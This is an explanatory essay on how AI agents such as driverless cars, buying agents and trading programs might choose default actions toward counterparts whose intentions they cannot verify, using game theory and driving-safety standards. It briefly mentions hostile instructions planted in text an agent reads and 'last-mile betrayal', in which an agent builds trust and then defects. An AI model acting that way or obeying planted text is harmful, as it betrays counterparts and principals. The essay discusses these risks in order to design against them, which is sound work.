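# Default actions for AI agents that cannot verify a counterpart's intentions

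## The situation and the choices open to the agent

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking a series of actions on its own, such as driving a car, negotiating a price or trading in a market. It regularly meets a counterpart, human or artificial, who wants the same stretch of road or better terms in the same deal. The agent usually cannot check what the counterpart intends. Its default action is what it does when it lacks the evidence to choose otherwise. It may yield, giving up the contested thing or lowering its guard to avoid a conflict. It may hold firm, keeping its course, price or guard and leaving any concession to the counterpart. It may also have other options, and the right choice depends heavily on the encounter.

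The problem is older than AI. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), a survey written for that year's economics prize, describes Schelling's example of two trucks loaded with dynamite that meet on a road wide enough for one. Schelling counted this as bargaining, like a negotiation between a buyer and a seller. Each driver would like the other to back up, but both would rather back up than reach no agreement.

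### Three encounters

A driverless car is approaching a pedestrian who seems about to step off the kerb. If both keep going, they will reach the same point in the road at the same time. The pedestrian is looking towards the car, or possibly past it.

A buying agent is negotiating to buy 500 office chairs for its principal, the organisation it acts for. It may pay up to $100 a chair, so $100 is its reservation price, the worst price at which it would still make a deal. It has offered $75. The selling agent replies that its principal cannot go below $95. That may be true, or the principal might accept $70. Trade between agents already happens on a small scale. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents acting for 69 of the company's employees made 186 deals with one another for real belongings, worth just over $4,000 in total.

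A stranger asks a trading program to quote prices at which it will buy and sell a block of shares. The stranger may have an ordinary reason to trade, such as needing cash by Friday, or may know that the share price is about to move, in which case the program would lose money to the stranger by quoting generously.

### What the agent can check and what it cannot

An agent can verify a counterpart's identity more easily than its intentions. A selling agent can present a credential, a cryptographically signed record that ties it to a company, and software can verify the signature at once. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) surveyed the mechanisms for doing this in *AI Identity* and found that all of them authenticate a token or certificate but not the model, its instructions or the purpose of its next step. An agent with valid credentials can therefore depart from its mandate a moment after the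 check. Somebody may have planted hostile instructions in a text it reads, or the model may respond differently, since the same model can give different outputs to the same input. Agent cards, the public files in which some agents advertise their skills and operators, offer even less assurance, because each operator writes its own card and no third party vouches for how the agent behaves.

Newer schemes go further. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) sets out requirements that would let one organisation check which model and prompt another's agent is actually running, and trace every action to the agent responsible. This would be useful because the buying agent would know that nobody had swapped the other agent's model or tampered with its instructions, and its own principal would know whom to complain to. But the other agent's approved instructions may well tell it to bluff.

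There is also reason to doubt that any scheme could close the gap completely. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) contrasts intent with rule-following. A system can predict that a purchase will stay within budget and later confirm whether it did. It cannot confirm a prediction about intent in this way, because the state of mind is unobservable, so any measure of intent remains an estimate. The argument is about a user's intent towards the user's own agent, but it applies at least as well to the pedestrian, who carries no credential and whose intent a second before stepping out remains unknown even after the car detects the step.

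The agent can ask its counterpart, but the counterpart can easily give a false answer. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) use the title term for messages that are costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. Such messages prove nothing by themselves but can still be informative. In one of the paper's examples, an employer has a demanding job and an easy one, and asks a new recruit how able she is. If she would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays more and she wants it whatever her ability, her answer is worthless. The selling agent's answer of $95 is similarly worthless, because a seller would like the buyer to believe it whether or not it is true. A pedestrian waving the car through is closer to the first case, since neither party wants a collision.

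An agent can prove some of its claims to a counterpart. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe cryptographic methods that let an agent certify that it has sufficient funds without revealing its balance. No similar method can certify that an agent is acting in good faith.

Conduct is often better evidence than talk, but a hostile agent can copy whatever a friendly one does, as long as it stands to gain more in the end than it gives up by copying. Reid and colleagues describe "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds trust over many dealings and then defects when the stakes are highest. A stranger might trade harmlessly with the program for months in small amounts and then arrive with a large order and inside knowledge. Keeping records of past conduct helps only if identities persist, since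 an agent that can return under a new name can escape its record.

Where no shared rules bind the two sides, the same report advises treating every counterpart as potentially hostile, however cooperative it seems at first. This is sound security advice, but it doesn't settle whether the agent should yield or hold firm. An agent that assumes the worst has reason to yield to the pedestrian by braking, but to hold firm with the stranger who wants a quote.

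### The choices

Six actions cover most of what an agent can do in these encounters.

| Choice | Car and pedestrian | Buying agent | Trading program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | Brake and let the pedestrian cross | Pay $95 | Quote close to its own estimate of the shares' value |
| Hold firm | Keep its speed and leave the pedestrian to stop | Repeat the offer of $75 | Quote with a wide margin on either side |
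| Wait | Slow a little and watch | Leave the $95 unanswered for a day | Delay the quote until other trades show where the price is heading |
| Withdraw | Turn off or change lanes, if there is room | Break off and buy elsewhere | Decline to quote |
| Ask the counterpart | Show a "go ahead" sign and look for a response | Request evidence of the seller's costs | Ask how much the stranger wants to trade, and for whom |
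| Refer to a human | Call a remote operator | Ask the principal whether $95 is acceptable | Pass the request to a human dealer |

The last four sometimes avoid the choice between yielding and holding firm, but just as often they turn into one or the other. A car that slows to watch has partly yielded, and the pedestrian will probably take it that way. A buyer that goes silent is holding firm. A trading program that pauses after publishing a quote leaves its offer open to anyone who wants to take it, so its pause is a form of yielding.

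An agent can refer a decision to its principal only if there is time to wait for an answer. The buying agent can wait until Monday, but the car has perhaps two seconds. Reid and colleagues recommend requiring the principal's explicit approval before an agent makes any irreversible or high-value commitment, and writing down the conditions for withdrawal in advance. By design, the agents in Project Deal did not consult their humans during the bargaining, though Anthropic says it doesn't think companies should deploy agents this way in the real world.

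Every agent has a default, even if its designers never thought about one. A self-driving car with no rule for hesitant pedestrians will still brake or not brake, depending on a threshold that an engineer set for another purpose. A negotiating program that receives no usable reply will eventually time out, and whatever the code does then is its default. An agent built on a language model has habits from its training, including a tendency to cooperate that Reid and colleagues consider a weakness when one party in a group is hostile.

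### Two payoff tables

Game theorists represent encounters like these as small tables, with a row for each action the agent can take and a column for each action the counterpart can take. Each party chooses without seeing the other's choice. Each cell holds two numbers, the agent's payoff and then the counterpart's. A payoff measures how good the outcome is for the party receiving it, and it need not be money.

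The game of Chicken takes its name from two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve.

| Chicken | Counterpart yields | Counterpart holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent yields** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Agent holds firm** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If both yield, neither gains or loses. If one yields and the other holds firm, the one who yields loses 1 and the other gains 1. If both hold firm, each loses 10. The car and the pedestrian face roughly this game, although a real collision is far worse than ten small delays, and worse for the pedestrian than for the car.

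The Stag Hunt comes from Rousseau's remark about hunters who leave their posts to chase a passing hare. The payoffs here are from Skyrms's *The Stag Hunt* (2001).

| Stag Hunt | Counterpart trusts | Counterpart does not trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent trusts** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent does not trust** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In a Stag Hunt, two hunters who stay at their posts catch the stag and get 4 each. A hunter who waits for the stag alone gets nothing, and one who goes after hare gets 3 whatever the other does. Trusting corresponds to yielding, or lowering one's guard, and not trusting corresponds to holding firm. The trading program's problem somewhat resembles this game, since a close price benefits both the program and an honest customer but exposes the program to a dishonest one. The chair sale involves both games. Dividing the gap between $75 and $95 is Chicken, with a lost sale as the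 crash. Deciding whether to show each other their real figures is closer to a Stag Hunt for the two agents.

A best response is the action that serves a player best, given what the other player does. In Chicken, the agent does best by doing the opposite of its counterpart, yielding to a firm one (−1 instead of −10) and holding firm against one that yields (1 instead of 0). In the Stag Hunt, it does best by doing the same as its counterpart, trusting one that trusts (4 instead of 3) and refusing to trust one that does not (3 instead of 0). An agent that considers only the worst possible outcome of each action will yield in Chicken and refuse to trust in the Stag Hunt, so an instruction to "play safe" leads to different kinds of behaviour in the two games.

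A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices in which neither player would gain by changing alone. Chicken has two equilibria in which one player yields and the other holds firm. The table doesn't show which player should yield, so two strangers may each choose the equilibrium that favours them, both hold firm, and crash. In a third equilibrium, both players choose at random, each holding firm just often enough that the other does equally well on average by yielding or holding firm. This equilibrium includes some chance of a crash.

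In the Stag Hunt, mutual trust and mutual distrust are both equilibria. Everyone prefers the first, but Skyrms observes that a player who thought the counterpart equally likely to trust or not would still hunt hare, the option that requires no trust. Trust can therefore fail even when nobody is hostile. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences quotes Schelling's story of a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar on the stairs at night. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot for fear that the other is about to.

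Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to a statement of intent. It is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. In Chicken, "I am not stopping" passes the first test but fails the second, because a player who secretly plans to yield also wants the other to believe it. The other player would then yield too, and the speaker would get 0 instead of −1. "After you" is more credible, because a player who said it and then drove on would collide with a listener who had believed it.

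"I will trust you" is also self-committing in the Stag Hunt. With Skyrms's payoffs, a hunter who plans to chase hare gains nothing by lying, because the hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does. In the game theorist Robert Aumann's version, a hunter who chases hare gets 8 if the other hunts stag but only 7 if both chase hare, so even a hunter who plans to chase hare gains by persuading the other to hunt stag. Aumann concluded that talk achieves nothing in this version. Farrell and Rabin suspect that it would still help a good deal, and they remark that people lie less than the theory predicts. A designer would be rash to rely on that remark when the counterpart is a machine, because *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) treats it as an open question whether language models depart from the theory as people do.

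All of this assumes that the agent knows the counterpart's payoffs, but it cannot verify those either. If the counterpart in Chicken would lose only 0.5 in a crash instead of 10, holding firm is its best response whatever the agent does, so waiting for it to give way will fail.

A commitment is a policy that a player fixes in advance and reveals to the counterpart, so that the counterpart adapts to it. The standard example is a general who burns the bridges behind the troops so the enemy knows they will not retreat. In Chicken, a player known to be unable to yield gets 1, because the counterpart's best response is to yield. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences adds that the commitment must be irreversible or very hard to undo, and that things go badly if both sides make incompatible commitments, which in the table means −10 each. A known policy of yielding is also a commitment. In Chicken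 it gives the counterpart reason to hold firm every time, so the yielding player loses 1 per meeting. In the Stag Hunt, a known policy of trusting makes trust the counterpart's best response, and both sides get 4. A company that installs the same default in thousands of cars or purchasing agents may make a commitment unintentionally, once the people and programs that meet them have worked out what they do.

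## Working out when yielding is the better bet

To choose a default, a designer needs to estimate what each outcome is worth and the probability, p, that the counterpart will hold firm. The break-even probability is the value of p at which yielding and holding firm are equally good. In Chicken, an agent does better to yield when p is above that value and to hold firm when p is below it.

### The break-even probability in Chicken

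Take the Chicken table from the previous section, but write the cost of a clash as C instead of 10.

An agent that yields gets 0 if the counterpart also yields and −1 if the counterpart holds firm. On average it gets

(1 − p) × 0 + p × (−1) = −p

An agent that holds firm gets 1 if the counterpart yields and −C if it does not. On average it gets

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−C) = 1 − p − pC

Holding firm is therefore better when

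1 − p − pC > −p

1 > pC

p < 1/C

If the agent would lose 10 in a clash, it should hold firm only when the counterpart has less than a 10% chance of doing the same. If it would lose 10,000, the threshold is one in 10,000. Suppose the chance is 5%. With a loss of 10, holding firm is worth 0.45 on average and yielding is worth −0.05. With a loss of 10,000, holding firm is worth about −499, while yielding is still worth −0.05.

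This mostly settles the case of the pedestrian at the kerb. To be 95% confident that p is below one in 10,000, a car's designers would need records of about 30,000 comparable encounters in which no pedestrian kept going. They could hardly collect that many records for pedestrians who already look about to step out. They must also decide whose losses to include in C, which would be far too small if it covered only damage to the car.

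The same arithmetic works for other payoffs. Let G be what the agent gains by holding firm instead of yielding if the counterpart gives way, and L what it loses by holding firm instead of yielding if the counterpart also holds firm. The two choices are equally good when the probability that the counterpart will hold firm is G/(G + L), and yielding is better above that. For the buying agent, paying $95 leaves its principal $5 a chair better off than its limit of $100. Repeating the $75 offer leaves the principal $25 a chair better off if the seller accepts and no better off if the sale collapses. So G is 20, L is 5, and the agent should repeat its offer unless it is at least 80% sure that the seller will refuse. This assumes that a failed deal has no further cost. If having no chairs would cost the principal another $75 each, L rises to 80 and the threshold drops to 20%.

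### Doubt about the odds and doubt about the stakes

A designer will rarely know p exactly, but in a single encounter the expected value of p is enough, because both averages above are linear in p. An agent that thinks p is equally likely to be 2% or 18% should act as if it were 10%. The spread matters only if the agent can learn which figure is right before it acts, or will meet the same counterpart again.

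Uncertainty about how bad a clash would be can greatly lower the threshold. Suppose a clash has a 99% chance of causing a loss of 10 and a 1% chance of causing a loss of 10,000. The average loss is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 10,000, or about 110, so the threshold drops from 10% to about 0.9%. Nearly all of that average comes from the unlikely case, so a designer who estimates C from typical clashes will set the threshold about eleven times too high.

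The expected loss is even higher if counterparts hold firm more often in encounters where a clash would be severe. A small child, for example, is both less likely to stop for a car and more likely to die if hit. Suppose counterparts hold firm 0.2% of the time in ordinary encounters and 5% of the time in the one in 100 where a clash would mean a loss of 10,000. The average p is about 0.25%, well under the 0.9% threshold, but the expected loss from clashes is about 5, against a prize of 1, so the agent should yield. The designer has to multiply p by C within each kind of encounter and then average the results, because multiplying the two averages gives the wrong answer.

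People may also weigh the stakes differently from the formula. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) models AI agents as maximisers of expected value and people by prospect theory, in which people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains (typically 2.25 times as much) and overweight small probabilities. With the typical values the paper cites, a person playing the version with C at 10 would hold firm only while p stayed below about 2%, instead of 10%. Such a person would yield sooner than the agent would in the same position, which lowers the agent's estimate of p. The paper offers the model as a way to compare preferences, not as a prediction, and the model doesn't apply to a pedestrian who has not seen the car and so isn't weighing the stakes.

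All these figures are based on a fixed p. Once counterparts know an agent's default, they adapt to it, so the p a designer measured before release may no longer be accurate.

### The same sum for the Stag Hunt

With Skyrms's payoffs, if the other hunter trusts with probability q, trusting is worth 4q on average and not trusting is worth 3. Trusting is therefore better only when q is above 3/4.

The threshold rises quickly if misplaced trust does serious damage. If a hunter who trusts a partner who doesn't cooperate loses 100 instead of getting nothing, q has to exceed 103/104, or about 99%.

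Let p again be the chance that the counterpart holds firm. In the Stag Hunt, yielding means trusting and holding firm means not trusting, and the agent should trust when p is below 25%. If new evidence raises p from 5% to 30%, the agent should switch from holding firm to yielding in Chicken with C at 10, but from yielding to holding firm in the Stag Hunt.

### Strategic substitutes and strategic complements

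Economists call actions strategic substitutes when firmness on one side gives the other side reason to be softer, as in Chicken, and strategic complements when it gives the other side reason to be firmer too, as in the Stag Hunt. The terms come from the study of competing companies. *Multimarket Oligopoly*, a working paper on firms that compete in more than one market, found that whether aggression in one market helps a firm in another depends partly on whether the actions are strategic substitutes or complements.

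The economists Baliga and Sjöström, in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), put both games into one formula. Mutual yielding counts as zero. Holding firm costs c whatever happens, and brings a gain of μ if the counterpart yields. Yielding to a firm counterpart costs d. The net gain from holding firm instead of yielding is then

μ − c + (d − μ)p

If d is larger than μ, holding firm becomes more attractive as p rises, and the actions are complements. If d is smaller than μ, holding firm becomes less attractive as p rises, and the actions are substitutes. Subtracting 4 from every payoff in the Stag Hunt sets the payoff for mutual trust to zero, and the two tables then fit the formula as follows.

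| | Chicken, C = 10 | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of holding firm, c | 10 | 1 |
| Gain if the counterpart yields, μ | 11 | 0 |
| Cost of yielding to a firm counterpart, d | 1 | 4 |
| Net gain from holding firm | 1 − 10p | −1 + 4p |
| Hold firm when | p is below 10% | p is above 25% |

### How a small doubt unravels trust

So far only p has been uncertain. In Baliga and Sjöström's models, neither side knows the other's c, and this can destroy trust even when both sides want it.

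In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) consider two countries that each decide whether to build new weapons. Nearly every possible government would prefer that neither country build, and would build only out of fear that the other might. A very few would build regardless. Under certain conditions, even a tiny chance of facing one of those few leads every government to build.

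Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, give a simpler version that is easy to work through with numbers. Suppose the cost of arming is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. Being unarmed against an armed neighbour means a loss of 12, and being the only one armed brings a gain of 0.1. Only the 1% of governments with a cost below 0.1 would arm against a neighbour they knew to be peaceful. But a government that can't tell whether its neighbour is in that 1% faces a 1% chance of losing 12, which is enough to make every government with a cost up to about 0.22 arm as well. The share that arm is now 2.2%, and that higher risk leads governments with costs up to 0.36 to arm too. By the eighteenth round of this reasoning every government arms, although 99 in 100 would have stayed unarmed if they were sure their neighbour was peaceful.

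If being caught unarmed means a loss of 6 instead of 12, the reasoning stops early and only 2.4% of governments arm. Committed aggressors make up 1% in both cases, but at 12 the fear of being caught unarmed outweighs even the most reluctant government's loss from arming.

For other distributions of costs, the 2004 paper gives a "multiplier condition". Let F(c) be the share of governments whose cost is c or less. If F(c) × d is at least c for every possible c, everyone arms, however rare aggressors are. The condition fails when few governments have low costs, or when each side already has a good idea of the other's cost. The unravelling also requires both governments to be unsure of each other's cost. If one government's cost is public knowledge and aggressors are rare enough, an equilibrium in which almost nobody arms exists again. A designer therefore has a reason to make an agent's payoffs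 verifiable even when the counterpart's are not.

Few real decision-makers reason through eighteen rounds, so the model probably overstates how completely trust collapses. But it does show that the rarity of hostile counterparts isn't enough to justify a trusting default.

Talk can help here, though indirectly. Baliga and Sjöström describe an equilibrium where each government first announces "hawk" or "dove". Peaceful governments and the most aggressive ones both say "dove", while moderately tough ones say "hawk". If both say "hawk", neither arms, because each has learned that the other is not a committed aggressor. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both arm. If both say "dove", neither arms unless it is an aggressor. Because the moderately tough governments identify themselves, fear no longer spreads from one type of government to the next, and the chance of an arms race falls from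 certainty to almost nothing as long as aggressors are rare. Strangers seem unlikely to settle on this code without prior agreement, but two software agents could have it written into a shared protocol.

The result is also uncertain. In *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (2013), Acharya and Ramsay modeled countries that are slightly unsure whether they are in a Stag Hunt or a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which refusing to cooperate gives a player a better outcome whatever the other player does. They found that communication might fail to defuse the tension between these countries.

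How a third party can manipulate the players depends on whether their actions are complements or substitutes. The 2012 paper adds an extremist who knows one player's true cost and can only make public statements. When actions are complements, a hawkish extremist can start a conflict that neither player wants. It speaks up only when its own side's player is wavering. The other player then expects aggression and takes a harder line, and the wavering player does the same in response. The extremist's silence also does harm, because it suggests that its side's player was too aggressive to need provoking. When actions are substitutes, a hawkish extremist has no influence, but a dovish one does, because a public call for peace reveals that its own side will back down, which makes the other side bolder.

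Doubt also has a different effect in Chicken, where fear of meeting a reckless opponent makes cautious players yield. Baliga and Sjöström note that uncertainty can then promote peace by keeping greed in check. Cautious players lose out in that peace, because bolder ones learn that they can push them.

### Deciding without a probability

Some designers will feel unable to put any number on p. Two well-known rules do without one.

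Maximin, the formal name for playing safe, means choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad. In Chicken, that action is yielding. An agent that follows this rule acts as if the counterpart will do whatever hurts the agent most, and it yields no matter how much it could gain by winning.

Minimax regret compares each result with the best the agent could have had, given what the counterpart did. If both yield, the agent gets 0 when it could have had 1 by holding firm, a regret of 1. If both hold firm, it gets −10 when it could have had −1 by yielding, a regret of 9. The other two outcomes have zero regret. The agent picks the action with the smaller maximum regret, so it yields.

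| Rule | Chicken, C = 10 | Stag Hunt | Chairs at $95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Hold firm if p is below 10% | Trust if p is below 25% | Repeat $75 if p is below 80% |
| Maximin | Yield | Do not trust | Pay $95 |
| Minimax regret | Yield | Do not trust | Repeat $75 |

The rules lead to different choices in the chair sale. A maximin buyer pays $95 because that guarantees a benefit of $5, while holding out may bring nothing. It would also pay any other price under $100 that the seller insisted on, even $99. A buyer using minimax regret repeats its offer because it might miss $20 by paying and only $5 by holding out.

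When each side has two actions, minimax regret always gives the same answer as expected value with p set at 50%. A designer who has any evidence that p is far from 50% would do better to use it. Maximin is easier to defend when a clash could kill someone and p is little more than a guess, but in those cases an expected-value calculation with a realistic value of C will nearly always favor yielding too. When the stakes are moderate and the rules give different answers, a rough estimate of p is usually worth making.

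### Telling which game it is

An agent can identify the game from its own side by asking what it would do if it knew the counterpart would hold firm, and what it would do if it knew the counterpart would yield.

| | Would yield to a firm counterpart | Would hold firm against a firm counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| **Would hold firm against a yielding counterpart** | Chicken: the higher p is, the stronger the case for yielding | Hold firm, whatever p is |
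| **Would yield to a yielding counterpart** | Yield, whatever p is | Stag Hunt: the higher p is, the stronger the case for holding firm |

The buying agent would pay $95 if it knew the seller could not lower the price and would hold out if it knew the seller could, so its problem is Chicken. The trading program would quote a wide margin to a stranger with inside knowledge and a narrow one to an honest customer, as in a Stag Hunt. The designer should then ask the same two questions from the counterpart's side, because the answers may differ. If the counterpart is acting out of fear, standing firm to make it back down will have the opposite effect, and the two may then provoke each other further.

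The circumstances of a dispute can also help identify the game. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) derive the game from a territorial dispute. They find complements when the losses from fighting are small and striking first brings a large advantage, and substitutes otherwise. If the land can be divided and each further piece is worth less than the one before, a country cares more about keeping what it has than about taking more, and fear can drive the conflict. If only the whole is worth having, the game is always Chicken. Large losses from fighting usually indicate Chicken too, but Baliga and Sjöström note that when a surprise attack leads automatically to war, a large first-strike advantage can still produce complements.

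With complements, they recommend diplomacy that builds confidence, but with substitutes, deterrence matters most and looking weak is dangerous. They give 1914 as an example of a mistake. Trenches had given the defender the advantage and made wars long and costly, but Germany and Britain believed that the attacker still had it. The two economists blame policies built on the wrong game, although they warn in their 2011 paper that arguments about the origins of wars rest on subjective readings of history.

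The tables show roughly how much an agent loses by such mistakes if it predicts its counterpart perfectly but has the wrong game in mind. If it mistakes Chicken for a Stag Hunt, it copies its counterpart, and gets 9 less than it could have against a firm counterpart and 1 less against one that yields. If it mistakes a Stag Hunt for Chicken, it does the opposite of its counterpart, and gets 3 less than it could have by trusting a counterpart that does not trust and 1 less by distrusting one that does.

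A designer who cannot tell which game the agent is in can average over the two, provided the payoffs are on the same scale. If both tables are equally likely and p is the same in each, the net gain from holding firm is half of (1 − 10p) plus half of (−1 + 4p), which is −3p, so yielding is better whenever the counterpart might hold firm. But if the payoff for trusting alone is −100, the average becomes 47p, and holding firm is better at every p above zero. The designer's most useful next step is then to find out whether the crash or the betrayal would be worse.

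## Choosing a fallback that is safe, and why stopping may not be

The calculations so far have used a small, fixed loss for yielding. But the state an agent ends up in after yielding may also be dangerous. A car that stops for a pedestrian on a quiet street loses a few seconds, but one that stops on a level crossing may be hit by a train. The designer therefore has to choose the fallback state, which the agent enters when it cannot continue safely, as carefully as the rule for when to yield.

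### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

A fail-safe system moves to a state that does little harm when something breaks or is in doubt. Train brakes are the usual example. Air pressure keeps them released, so if a hose bursts, the brakes come on and the train stops. Stopping is safe here because signals keep other trains away.

A fail-operational system has to keep working after a failure because it can't stop safely. An airliner can't stop in mid-air, for example, so it has more than one engine and can fly on to an airport if one fails.

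Shutting down is a good response to a suspected fault only if the machine is standing still. A driverless car can safely shut down at the kerb, but in the middle lane of a freeway it must keep steering and braking until it reaches somewhere to stop. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, small rounding errors made the driving system of a test car belonging to the company Pony.ai shut down in October 2021, and the car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds.

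An agent can be unsure of a counterpart's intentions without having a fault. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) distinguishes functional safety, which concerns broken hardware and software bugs, from nominal safety, which concerns whether a car in working order makes safe decisions. A car that cannot tell what a pedestrian will do still has its brakes, steering and sensors, so it can usually do something better than an emergency stop.

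### What the rules require

SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines the levels of driving automation, calls a car's fallback state a minimal risk condition. The 2021 edition defines this as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A level 3 system may ask a person in the car to take over, but a level 4 or 5 system must reach the condition by itself. Stopping on the shoulder or in a traffic lane can qualify, so a car may be in a minimal risk condition while it blocks a fire engine.

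On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. They must also have an audited safety management system and keep monitoring their cars after release (UN News, 2026).

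GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records a May amendment that replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The new phrase is more modest, since a mitigated risk need not be the smallest one available. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment on the April draft, noted that manufacturers would not have to report a car that reached its fallback state but stopped in an unsafe place. Under that rule, a fleet could often stop in unsafe places without its manufacturer having to report it. The draft also did not define an unsafe place.

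California's rules of April 2026 deal with this more directly. Manufacturers must describe how a car reaches a minimal risk condition, and how it comes to a controlled stop if the system is too damaged to do so. They must also report each "vehicle immobilization", in which a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue until somebody retrieves or drives it. The report must include how long the car stood there and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, stopped on rail tracks, or stalled at the same time as other cars from the same company.

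### Limiting what a counterpart might do

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, argue that it would take far too much driving to show from driving records that a car yields often enough. They want no more than one death per billion hours on the road. Showing that a car meets this target would take about 30 billion miles of driving, which would have to be repeated after every change to the planning software.

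Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) doesn't try to read a counterpart's intentions. The designer sets limits on what other road users can reasonably be expected to do, and the car stays in positions from which it can cope with anything inside those limits. This can't prevent every accident, because a car boxed in on a freeway can't stop the cars around it from hitting it. The aim is that the car never causes an accident and can compensate for other people's reasonable mistakes.

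The simplest case is one car following another in a single lane. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it reasonably can. The rear car speeds up for a moment before it responds, and then brakes. The smallest safe gap between them is

vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v is the rear car's speed and u is the front car's. The rear car's response time is t, its greatest acceleration during that time is a, and the gentlest braking it will apply afterwards is b. B is the hardest braking the designer expects from the front car. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is the distance it covers while braking, and the last is the front car's stopping distance. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

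Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, or about 45 mph. Let t be half a second, and let a, b and B be 2, 5 and 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it brakes and 44.1 metres while braking, and the front car needs 25 metres to stop. The gap must be at least 10.25 + 44.1 − 25 = 29.35 metres, which is about a second and a half of driving at that speed.

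When the gap falls below that, the rear car must make what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a proper response. During its response time, it may do anything except accelerate at more than a. After that, it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it must not set off until the gap is safe.

We can prove by induction that this prevents the rear car from hitting the front one. The car starts with a safe gap. Whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the formula guarantees enough room for the proper response, which ends in a safe gap or a standstill, so the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the result for movement along the lane with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof.

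When several cars are nearby, an RSS car calculates an acceleration limit for each one and follows the strictest. This works only because no limit ever requires it to speed up. If it also had to accelerate away from a car closing in from behind, it could face contradictory requirements.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving combined with a permission to drive assertively. Under RSS, a car does not always have to yield and may hold its course as long as the gaps are safe.

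The same reasoning applies to the pedestrian at the kerb. With the figures above and no front car, a car doing 10 metres per second (22 mph) needs about 17 metres to stop, and one doing 5 needs about 6. If the pedestrian might step out at any moment, the car has to slow down before it gets that close. But a car that slowed down for everyone on the pavement would crawl through every town, so somebody has to decide which pedestrians it should slow down for.

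### Which assumptions are reasonable

IEEE 2846, published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumption that a safety model of this sort should make about other road users, such as how hard a car in front may brake and how fast a pedestrian may move. The standard does not set the values, so a manufacturer or regulator still has to choose them.

The main criticism of RSS is that its proof no longer holds if real drivers exceed these limits, while limits wide enough to cover every driver make the car too cautious to make progress. The next table shows how the safe gap in the example depends on B, and how many cars an hour one lane could carry if every car were 4.5 metres long and kept exactly that gap.

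| Hardest braking expected of the front car | Safe gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 21 m | 2,800 |
| 8 m/s² | 29 m | 2,100 |
| 10 m/s² | 34 m | 1,900 |
| No limit | 54 m | 1,200 |

A good car on a dry road can brake at about 10 m/s². If the designers of the car behind it assumed a maximum of 8 m/s², the front car can stop five metres shorter than they allowed for, and in the worst case the rear car hits it at about 16 mph. If they assumed no maximum, the rear car would have to treat every car ahead as if it were already standing still, and the lane would lose over 40% of its capacity.

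Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this trade-off and reply that regulators should set the numbers, with different values for icy roads and for robotic cars, which respond faster than people. *Vision Zero* (2019) adds that RSS is meant to allow agile driving and that its guarantee applies when everyone complies. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) calls full compliance unrealistic but still finds RSS useful for working out who was responsible for an accident. The reply is fair in that published numbers let everyone see how much risk the regulator has accepted, but someone still has to decide to accept that risk.

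Braking can also endanger the car behind. Under RSS, a car responds to danger ahead by braking and leaves the following driver to keep a safe distance, which people often don't. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported to California from 2018 to 2022, according to a study cited in the State Assembly's briefing. In 2023 the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, investigated the robotaxi company Cruise over complaints that its cars braked too hard and caused several such collisions. The driver behind may well be responsible under RSS, but people can still be injured. The car in the example brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and California now requires companies testing autonomous cars to report braking above that rate on faster roads if it lasts at least half a second.

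### Robotaxis that stopped in the wrong place

In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority complained to the state about robotaxis that stopped unexpectedly in traffic lanes for anywhere from a few minutes to hours. That August, Cruise cars stopped at junctions and blocked emergency responders, and the company agreed to halve its fleet. Activists immobilised robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their hoods, and pedestrians can exploit a cautious car just by stepping in front of it.

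A larger test came on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo robotaxis stopped at dark traffic lights with their hazard lights blinking. Some stopped in the middle of junctions, and other drivers had to swerve around them.

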